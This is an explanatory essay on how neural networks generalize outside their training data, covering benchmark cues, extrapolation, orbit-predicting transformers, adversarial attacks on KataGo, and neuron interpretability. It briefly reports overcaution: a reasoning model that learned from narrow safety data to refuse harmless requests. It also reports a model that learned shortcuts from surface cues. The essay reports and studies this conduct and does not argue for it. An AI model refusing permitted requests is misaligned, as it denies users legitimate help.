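The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their lead on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset of sentences that people wrote to fool strong models. This is probably because MNLI's second sentences contain words that hint at the answer. People who wrote contradictions often used "not", "no" or "never", and a simple classifier given only the second sentence gets 54% of MNLI right.

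The models might instead have memorized MNLI, which has been online for years. To rule this out, the researchers made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some pairs followed MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues.

| Test on new pairs | MNLI style | Without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Lead kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
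| Lead kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their lead on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were missing. This advantage reversed in the seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, which also removed words such as "not". So the old cue still influences models of 2026. But every model scored at least 93% on intact pairs that lacked the cues (first row), which supports the optimists. The models can evidently draw the inference, and a model given only half the sentence may reasonably guess from what is left.

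The new pairs cannot replace HANS, because they lack the cue, whereas in HANS it points to the wrong answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also did not test the effect of shared words, which they suggest may explain some of their results. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more accurate on inferences about metaphors when the two sentences shared more words. Those sentences also tended to be shorter, so the shared words may not be the cause.

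Reasoning before answering seems to help, but the evidence is limited. Grok 4.7 was the only model in the 2026 test that reasoned first. It kept 43% of its lead on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, a much smaller gap than the other models showed. On the new pairs, it still did better with MNLI-style sentences, keeping 50% compared with 42%.

Reasoning can also get worse if the training data reward a shortcut. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) describes a reasoning model trained on questions about what characters in a story believe, many of which it could answer from surface cues. A second language model rated the logical consistency of the first model's reasoning at 4.5 out of 10 before this training and 1.0 afterward. In the refusal studies, the 7B reasoning model rarely refused harmless requests before safety training, so it learned the shortcut from the narrow safety data despite its broad earlier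 training.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

For the stars and moons, the researchers knew every training picture and could move the objects to places where none had appeared in training. A language model's training text is too large for anyone to read, and companies often keep it secret. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large general-purpose models, defines reliability as including good performance under distribution shift, when a model's inputs differ from its training data. Testing for that requires knowing what the training data contained.

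OLMo is an exception because its training text is public. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of that text for exact runs of 13 words from the test sets. They found the first sentences of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round, but of only 21% of the MNLI items. The overlap was higher for ANLI, the harder test, because its passages came from Wikipedia. The second sentences, which people wrote for the tests, rarely appeared in either case. A search for exact runs misses paraphrases and translations, so it can confirm that a text was in the training data but can't rule it out.

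Across 80 comparisons, models lost about as much accuracy on items whose first sentence was in the training text as on other items. Having seen a benchmark's passages in training may therefore not matter if its questions are new.

Without access to the training text, researchers have to infer from a model's behavior whether it has seen a test item before, and that behavior can mislead them. In one common check, they hide a word from the item and see whether the model can supply it, which is a possible sign of memorization. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B recovered the exact word in 43% to 70% of sentence-pair items, but the word often appeared in the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the figure dropped to between 23% and 35%.

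Writing new test items guarantees that no model has seen those exact sentences, but the items can still contain old patterns. The MNLI-style pairs of 2026 described recent events, yet the models still benefited from a cue that crowdworkers had introduced years earlier. By contrast, in the study by Shaib and colleagues, each fact and each grammatical pattern was familiar, and only the combination was new. Whether such an input counts as out-of-distribution depends on which property a researcher compares with the training data, and a model may be relying on a different one.

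## Outside the training data: a fitted curve, planetary orbits and the game of Go

When a model's input is a single number, anyone can see where the training data ends, and a small network is simple enough to work out by hand. The neurons in this example are *rectified linear units*, or ReLUs, which replace a negative weighted sum $z$ with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

With one input, the graph of a ReLU is flat on one side of a joint and a sloping straight line on the other. A network that adds up several ReLUs therefore has a graph made of straight pieces, with a joint wherever a unit switches on.

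### Fitting a square between 0 and 2

Suppose the task is to learn $x^2$ from examples between 0 and 2. Four units with joints at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 do this well:

$$f(x) = 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x-0.5) + \text{ReLU}(x-1) + \text{ReLU}(x-1.5).$$

Each unit adds its slope to the slopes of the units before it, so the four pieces have slopes of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. Between 0 and 2 the network's error is at most 0.0625, so a test set from that range would show almost no error. Beyond 2 no further unit switches on, so the last piece continues at a slope of 3.5.

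| $x$ | $x^2$ | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.5625 | 1.625 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 |
| −3 | 9 | 0 |

Adding units doesn't solve the problem. If the joints are a distance $h$ apart, the last piece has a slope of $4-h$, and the network's output at $x = 10$ is $36 - 8h$. The output stays below 36 however many joints there are between 0 and 2.

A unit that switches on beyond 2 could bend the line upward. But its output is zero for every training example, so gradient descent never changes its weights. Its effect therefore depends entirely on its random starting values, which is an extreme case of underspecification.

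### When networks extrapolate correctly

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a general version of this result. They considered a very wide two-layer ReLU network, trained in small steps to minimize squared error, and followed its output along a straight line from the origin in any direction $v$. Far from the origin, moving a further distance $h$ changes the output by a fixed multiple of $h$:

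$$f\big((t+h)v\big) - f(tv) \;\to\; \beta_v h \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

The output of every ReLU network eventually becomes straight, because it has only finitely many joints. The theorem also shows that the slope's distance from its final value shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the outputs were almost perfectly straight just outside the training range (a linear fit gave R² above 0.99). The networks failed outside that range on squares, cosines and square roots.

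The networks extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training examples covered every direction from the origin. When one input had the same value in all the examples, or some inputs were never negative, they extrapolated wrongly. Xu and colleagues suggest this is one reason spurious correlations do harm. If a set of photographs shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of animal and background are missing, and the training data doesn't determine what the network will do with them.

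Other designs extrapolate differently. A two-layer network whose units square their input can continue $x^2$ correctly, but a four-layer one can't, because stacking more layers produces higher powers. Among the functions tested, networks whose units use the S-shaped function tanh work outside the training range only when the target is also tanh.

A designer can also build the difficult part of the task into the network. For example, the length of the shortest route to a town is the minimum, over all neighboring towns, of the shortest route to the neighbor plus the connecting road. Taking the minimum is the non-linear step. If the network already contains it, training only has to teach the addition, which is linear and which a ReLU network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues found that, with a suitable design and suitable training data, *graph neural networks*, which pass information between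 connected points, could solve such problems on larger maps than any in training. But the designer has to know part of the solution in advance. The theorem also doesn't directly cover transformers, because attention is not made of straight pieces.

### Filling gaps and going beyond the examples

Estimating $1.25^2$ from examples between 0 and 2 is *interpolation*, which means filling a gap between examples. Estimating $10^2$ from them is *extrapolation*. With more than one input, the usual way to separate the two is by the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) calls predictions inside the hull interpolation and predictions outside it extrapolation.

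This definition can give odd results even in two dimensions. If all the examples lie on a circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle. Every new point on the circle is then outside the hull, including one halfway between two neighboring examples.

In higher dimensions, the problem affects nearly all data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. If each example is a single number, a new number from the same source has a 999/1001 chance, or 99.8%, of falling between the lowest and highest. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. If these were independent, the chance of all of them falling within their training ranges would be $0.998^{3072}$, or about 0.2%, and the chance of landing inside the hull would be lower still. Real pixels are not independent, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*,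 argue from theory and experiments that interpolation almost never happens in datasets with more than 100 dimensions. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that classifying images required extrapolation even after a reduction to 64 features, though it describes the extent as limited.

Image networks still do well on ordinary test pictures, so being outside the hull can't be what makes them fail. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will generalize. Knowing which quantity has left its training range, and by how much, is more informative. A new photograph of a dog may be just outside the hull in thousands of directions, while $x = 10$ is five times the largest training example.

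### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Planetary motion is a good test of whether a model has learned a rule that applies beyond its training task, because scientists once went through the same steps. As *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) recounts, Johannes Kepler worked out his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's decades of naked-eye measurements. Kepler's laws describe orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$:

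$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained only to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. They encoded each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each covering an interval of equal size.

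The model predicted planets' positions in new solar systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeats the planet's last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

The researchers then tested the model's *inductive bias*, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when several rules fit the few examples it has seen. Under Newton's laws, a planet's future depends on its state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). They fine-tuned the transformer separately on 100 small datasets, in which each answer was a simple function of the state. If the model had organized its knowledge around the state, it should have generalized from these examples by giving similar answers for similar states. Instead, it often gave different answers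 for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions were poor even for our own solar system, for which it had been given 1% of the true forces. To find what law the predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of predictions from simulated systems.

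| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right) \times \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance at all. All five come from the same fine-tuned model, and the search returns its best formula even when no short formula fits well, so the formulas are not evidence that the model stores five laws. The safer conclusion is that the predicted forces follow no simple law.

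The search itself works, since it recovered Newton's law from all five samples when applied to a simple comparison model. That model received the true state and based each prediction on the two most similar training cases. Its task was easier than the transformer's, however, because the transformer had to extract the state from coordinates.

Another possible objection is that a planet's path around a much heavier star reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, even though the force depends on it. The researchers partly addressed this by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements reveal the masses. The search then returned a simpler but still incorrect formula, $m_1/e^r$.

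Vafa and colleagues found a possible explanation in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves, but when fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the right one. Training a model to predict moves rewards it for distinguishing boards only as far as predicting the next move requires. This partial knowledge still helped a transformer pretrained on Othello learn to identify which color had more pieces, which it did with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

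The researchers also gave three commercial language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without saying what the values represented. Most of the predictions were poor. The trial covered only five solar systems, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

### What changed when the training set-up changed

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. Dividing each coordinate into 7,000 tokens hides which positions are close together, because each token starts with its own random list of numbers. In the trained model, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these lists had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a model can't calculate accurate distances or forces.

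They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step, sometimes sending the predicted planet into the sun. To train the model to correct for these errors, they added random noise to the past positions during training. With a suitable amount of noise, these models predicted orbits better than models that used tokens.

The last change was to limit how many past positions the model could use. For short time steps $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

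$$\vec r_{i+1} \approx 2\vec r_i - \vec r_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec r_i}{|\vec r_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2.$$

Here $M$ is the mass of the star. Liu and colleagues trained models with different limits and tested what linear probes could read from the activations. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
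| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given two positions, the model represented the force almost perfectly, and given a hundred, it represented the ellipse. Models given more positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore doesn't push a model that receives many positions towards representing forces.

The result doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. All the simulated stars in the new study had the same mass, whereas in the original study the mass varied by a factor of ten. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its star's mass, so the model would have needed more than two there. As with the X-ray probes, the probes may also detect information that the model doesn't use. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but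 they present no test of this.

In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu disputes that learning ellipses is a failure. People can catch a ball without knowing Newton's equations, and several internal models may predict one kind of motion equally well. Liu adds that ellipses are no use for chaotic motion, so training on more varied tasks might favor Newton's approach. An ellipse works for one planet and one star, but it becomes a shortcut if the model is also meant to handle three bodies of similar mass that pull on one another.

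*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes another model that produced Kepler's third law, a network that learned from simulated positions and velocities. Frequencies found inside it scaled as the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the law's −1.5.

In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) tested whether a transformer that predicts radar signals from recordings of a person walking uses the Doppler law. Under this law, the frequency shift is proportional to the person's speed toward or away from the radar. The researchers multiplied this speed by various factors, left sideways movement unchanged, and checked whether the predicted shift changed in proportion. Half of the model's components were enough to reproduce 91% of its agreement with the law. The speeds tested went only slightly beyond those in the training data, so the results show that the model uses the law within roughly that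 range, but not whether it does so far outside it.

Models that control machines can also succeed without accurate internal predictions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies systems that learn to swing up a pendulum or balance a pole on a cart. When these systems worked from camera images, some earned high rewards even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one system that were trained on reward and planned with its predictions alone, performance on both tasks dropped sharply.

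### A superhuman Go program and circular groups

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The strongest programs have been far better than any human for years. KataGo, a leading public program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move.

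Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Its first successful strategy got KataGo to pass too early, so that the game ended while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written rule about when to pass completely stopped this strategy.

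The researchers then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This attacker lured KataGo into building a large group of stones in a rough circle, then surrounded and captured the group. The strategy also worked against KataGo without the repair.

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
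| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo, and the attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs. The original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either. The weakness is therefore not limited to KataGo or to one exact sequence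 of moves.

For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, then reversed its estimate, often just one move before it lost the group. To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on a position with a circular group and on the same position with one stone changed to break the circle. A few sets of neurons in layer 26 responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Retraining KataGo on circular positions changed the same neurons in a similar way. These results show where in the network the problem appears, but not what those neurons compute. Researchers have worked out the full algorithm a network uses only for much smaller networks.

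In December 2022, KataGo's developers began retraining it by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new network, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits of search. The researchers then trained the attacker further. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes further attacks on later networks.

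| KataGo network | Search per move | Win rate of the newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 visits | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 visits | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |

The developer had added examples of the previous attacks to the 2024 network's training data, but the attacker that beat it used a larger, more oblong circle. People can easily handle all these shapes. KataGo had evidently learned to handle particular circles better than circles in general. The retraining did make attacks harder to produce, and Wang and colleagues think that much more retraining might eventually make them impractical. Versions of KataGo newer than May 2024 may also do better.

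These positions are legal and made of ordinary stones, so they don't look extreme the way $x = 10$ does. A program that plays against itself probably sees few of them, because neither side has learned to aim for them.

### Proving theorems that nobody had proved

In 2026 language models also solved problems whose solutions could not have been in their training data. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

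A model could still have put such a proof together from familiar steps, and new results differ in how far they depart from known methods. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) describes AI-assisted searches that used a technique from 2006 to set records for a property of elliptic curves. By contrast, OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, introduced a completely new construction, according to Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years (reported by Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

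These proofs settle one version of the debate about extrapolation by showing that trained models can find things no person knew. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that programs trained by reward can create new knowledge, citing a move by the Go program AlphaGo that went against centuries of conventional wisdom. The proofs are stronger evidence than that move, because a proof is correct whether or not experts like it.

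But writing a proof also differs from fitting the curve at the start of this section. The small network had to produce the value at $x = 10$ directly. A language model could instead write the formula $x^2$ and leave the calculation to a computer, which would return 100 for $x = 10$ and be just as accurate for $x = 10{,}000$. Similarly, a proof is a finite text that covers infinitely many numbers. A model can write it using steps that are each fairly close to mathematics it has seen, even though the conclusion applies far beyond any example.

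A model can also fail many times and still find a proof. If each attempt at a problem has only a one in 1,000 chance of being correct, and the attempts are independent, 5,000 of them will include at least one correct proof with a probability of 99.3%. This is useful only if somebody can recognize the correct one. A *proof checker* makes that possible, because it is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and definitions by fixed rules. In practice, a model can also have each small step checked as it works and correct its mistakes.

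The Riemann proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. That is far more than anyone could read. The day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still had to confirm that the formal statement expressed the Riemann hypothesis, but they did not have to trust Claude. Proof checkers also find human errors. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes a checked version of a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Formalizing the proof exposed mistakes in the published arguments, most of them minor.

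A checker makes it harmless for a model to rely on unintended features when searching for a proof. If Claude tried a method because of an accidental pattern in its training data, the checker would still reject an invalid proof. The checker doesn't reveal how the model chose its steps, and its approval covers only the proof it checked, not the model's next answer. The Riemann proof therefore shows a model's best work, while the attacks on KataGo looked for KataGo's worst play, and a model can do extremely well on one of these measures and badly on the other.

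KataGo's search partially checks the moves its network suggests, and more search reduced the attacker's win rate. But the search evaluates most positions with the same network that misevaluates circular groups, so it can repeat the network's mistake. A proof checker can check a model's proof without using the model. No comparable check exists for a model's reading of a chest X-ray, where confirming the answer may take another scan, a laboratory test or several days of waiting.

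## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

The researchers who studied KataGo's weakness could identify which neurons reacted differently to circular groups, but not what those neurons computed. Earlier work on an image network had suggested that this would be hard to find out. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, described a neuron in the 2014 network InceptionV1 that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a *polysemantic neuron*, one that responds to several things that look unrelated.

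Polysemantic neurons make it harder to tell what a model relies on. When the cat-and-car neuron is active, the network may have detected either a cat or a car, and switching the neuron off affects how the network handles both. Le and colleagues had a similar problem with neurons that responded to both skin lesions and colored patches.

### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

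$$u_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad u_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad u_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If the features have strengths $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the two activations are $h = s_1u_1 + s_2u_2 + s_3u_3$. The next layer estimates the strength of feature $i$ as $\text{ReLU}(u_i \cdot h)$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

| Features present | The two activations | Estimates for features 1, 2 and 3 |
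|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Feature 1 at strength 1, feature 2 at 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| All three at strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the weighted sums for the other two are −0.5. The ReLU sets these to zero, so the estimates are exactly right. The estimates are wrong when several features are present. Two features at full strength each read as 0.5, a weak feature disappears next to a strong one, and three equally strong features cancel out.

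The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with at least one feature have more than one. If each is present in half of all inputs, the figure is 57%.

Both neurons in this example are polysemantic, since the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) fit into two neurons without interfering, but each neuron responds to both features.

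Superposition would make it hard to understand a network by examining one neuron at a time. Features would share a neuron because they rarely occur together, not because they are similar. Cats and cars are seldom both prominent in the same photograph, so a network could combine them with little harm to its performance, and it could equally well have combined cats with something else.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

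By 2023 many researchers were looking for better units than neurons. Nguyen, McLean and colleagues (2023), at Anthropic, concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small language model they studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on their interpretability scale, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

Their alternative was a *sparse autoencoder*, a second model that rewrites a layer's activations $h$ as a few active entries from a long list of learned directions $d_i$. Each entry has a strength $f_i$ that is zero or positive. Training adjusts the directions and the way the autoencoder computes the strengths to minimize

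$$\Big|\,h - \sum_i f_i d_i\,\Big|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activations, and the second penalizes it for using many entries or giving them large values. In the three-feature example, an ideal autoencoder would learn the directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$. Researchers could then study three entries that each have one meaning instead of two neurons that each have several.

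The penalty can also lead to the wrong list. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, describing the activations with two entries gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single entry that points halfway between $u_1$ and $u_2$ rebuilds the same activations exactly, with a penalty of only $\lambda$. If the two features often occur together, training may therefore create an entry for the combination, although the network represents two separate features.

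Autoencoders also lose information. When researchers replace one layer's activations in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicts text less accurately. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying how features interact across layers requires several autoencoders at once, which can make the predictions even worse.

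Bushnaq thought that many people outside interpretability research didn't realize this. Perhaps this was partly because almost all papers on autoencoders reported the damage on a linear scale, which makes equal rises in loss look equally bad. But a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements to a good model take the most computing power. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the criticism seemed right, but that converting a loss into computing power is difficult. He guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

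Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes applies here too. An autoencoder imitates part of the network, and an unintended feature might be in what it fails to reproduce. The main reason to accept these drawbacks was that neurons seemed to offer no usable alternative. That reason weakened when Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description using neurons can be just as sparse as one using autoencoder entries.

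### A V shape in cats and cars

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its best-known evidence, including his own. He now says the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. This explanation comes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

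If this is right, "cat or car" was the wrong label for the neuron, which should also respond to other objects with the same V shape. The mixture of cats and cars would no longer seem arbitrary, but the neuron still wouldn't be a cat detector. A network that recognizes cats partly by this shape is using a feature that its designers never specified.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also takes back the claim about the only circuit that *Zoom In* had presented as superposition. A feature for cars appeared to spread into a group of neurons for dogs, and the researchers had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network uses the combination, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

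He trained new versions of InceptionV1 to find out why it had looked so confusing. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable. When he added later improvements in network design and kept the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. He then varied the network's size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger versions divided these into specific cars. This counts against the explanation that small networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated features together, which would have given the smallest versions the strangest mixtures.

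These results are good evidence that poor network design caused much of the mess in InceptionV1, but they don't rule out superposition in other models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another early image network, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on the directions in which activations vary most. AlexNet predates InceptionV1, so it may have problems that newer designs have fixed.

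Cammarata's own explanation for most remaining mixtures, which he calls *recursive generalization*, is that a neuron extends its responses step by step to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might consider "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, since the phrase doesn't contain "iy", but the neuron's training history shows how one led to the other.

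The essay's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron in this model can activate positively or negatively, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

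Counting poles makes the figure look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron that responds to one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles that each respond to one thing. If 90% of poles responded to one thing and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would respond to one thing at each pole, and those two things could still differ.

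The estimate also depends on which responses the auditor counts as related. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and people might disagree about whether those are related. Some of its responses looked unrelated until Cammarata noticed that the next word in those passages was "boat", which his tool had missed because it checked only earlier words. He warns against relying heavily on a single score, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

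### Labels, effects and whole models

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay, according to Landymore's *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (2026). Several researchers were less convinced, including three in *MIT Technology Review*'s account, as relayed by *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but saw no reason to change his overall view of the field. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks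 the essay uses the word "readable" too loosely.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one:

- Can a person give a neuron a sensible label?
- Does the label predict when the neuron is active and what it does to the model's output?
- Do the labeled neurons add up to an account of the whole model?

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be right, because the first is about labels and the second is about the whole model. Researchers could label nearly every neuron without understanding what the model does as a whole. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

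### Testing whether labels predict anything

People who look long enough can often find a common thread even in an arbitrary mixture, but a label forced in this way should fail when someone uses it to make predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata co-wrote the paper, which partly answers the complaint that the essay was only a hunch.

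Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, the new loss would be about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

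The result means that a description of a neuron can focus on its strong activations, because removing all the weak ones at once has little effect. But Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders still applies, because in a well-trained model a small rise in loss can be equivalent to losing the gains from a lot of training.

The researchers then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of each. They tested the descriptions in three ways by giving them to another model, called the judge.

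| Task for the judge | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's activation on each token, so that the prediction can replace the neuron | Repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. Random text is seldom about a neuron's topic, so a judge could do well with a description that is only roughly right, such as "American states" for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. High accuracy on a balanced test also doesn't mean the judge can reliably identify rare events. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages. It would then wrongly flag about 50 passages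 for each one it flagged correctly.

Predicting activations token by token is harder. If switching off a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of this, a score of 73% would mean that the judge's predictions undo about 0.006. The test covers the neuron's strong activations and replaces one neuron at a time while the rest of the model works normally. It therefore can't show how the model would behave if descriptions replaced thousands of neurons at once, when their errors might add up.

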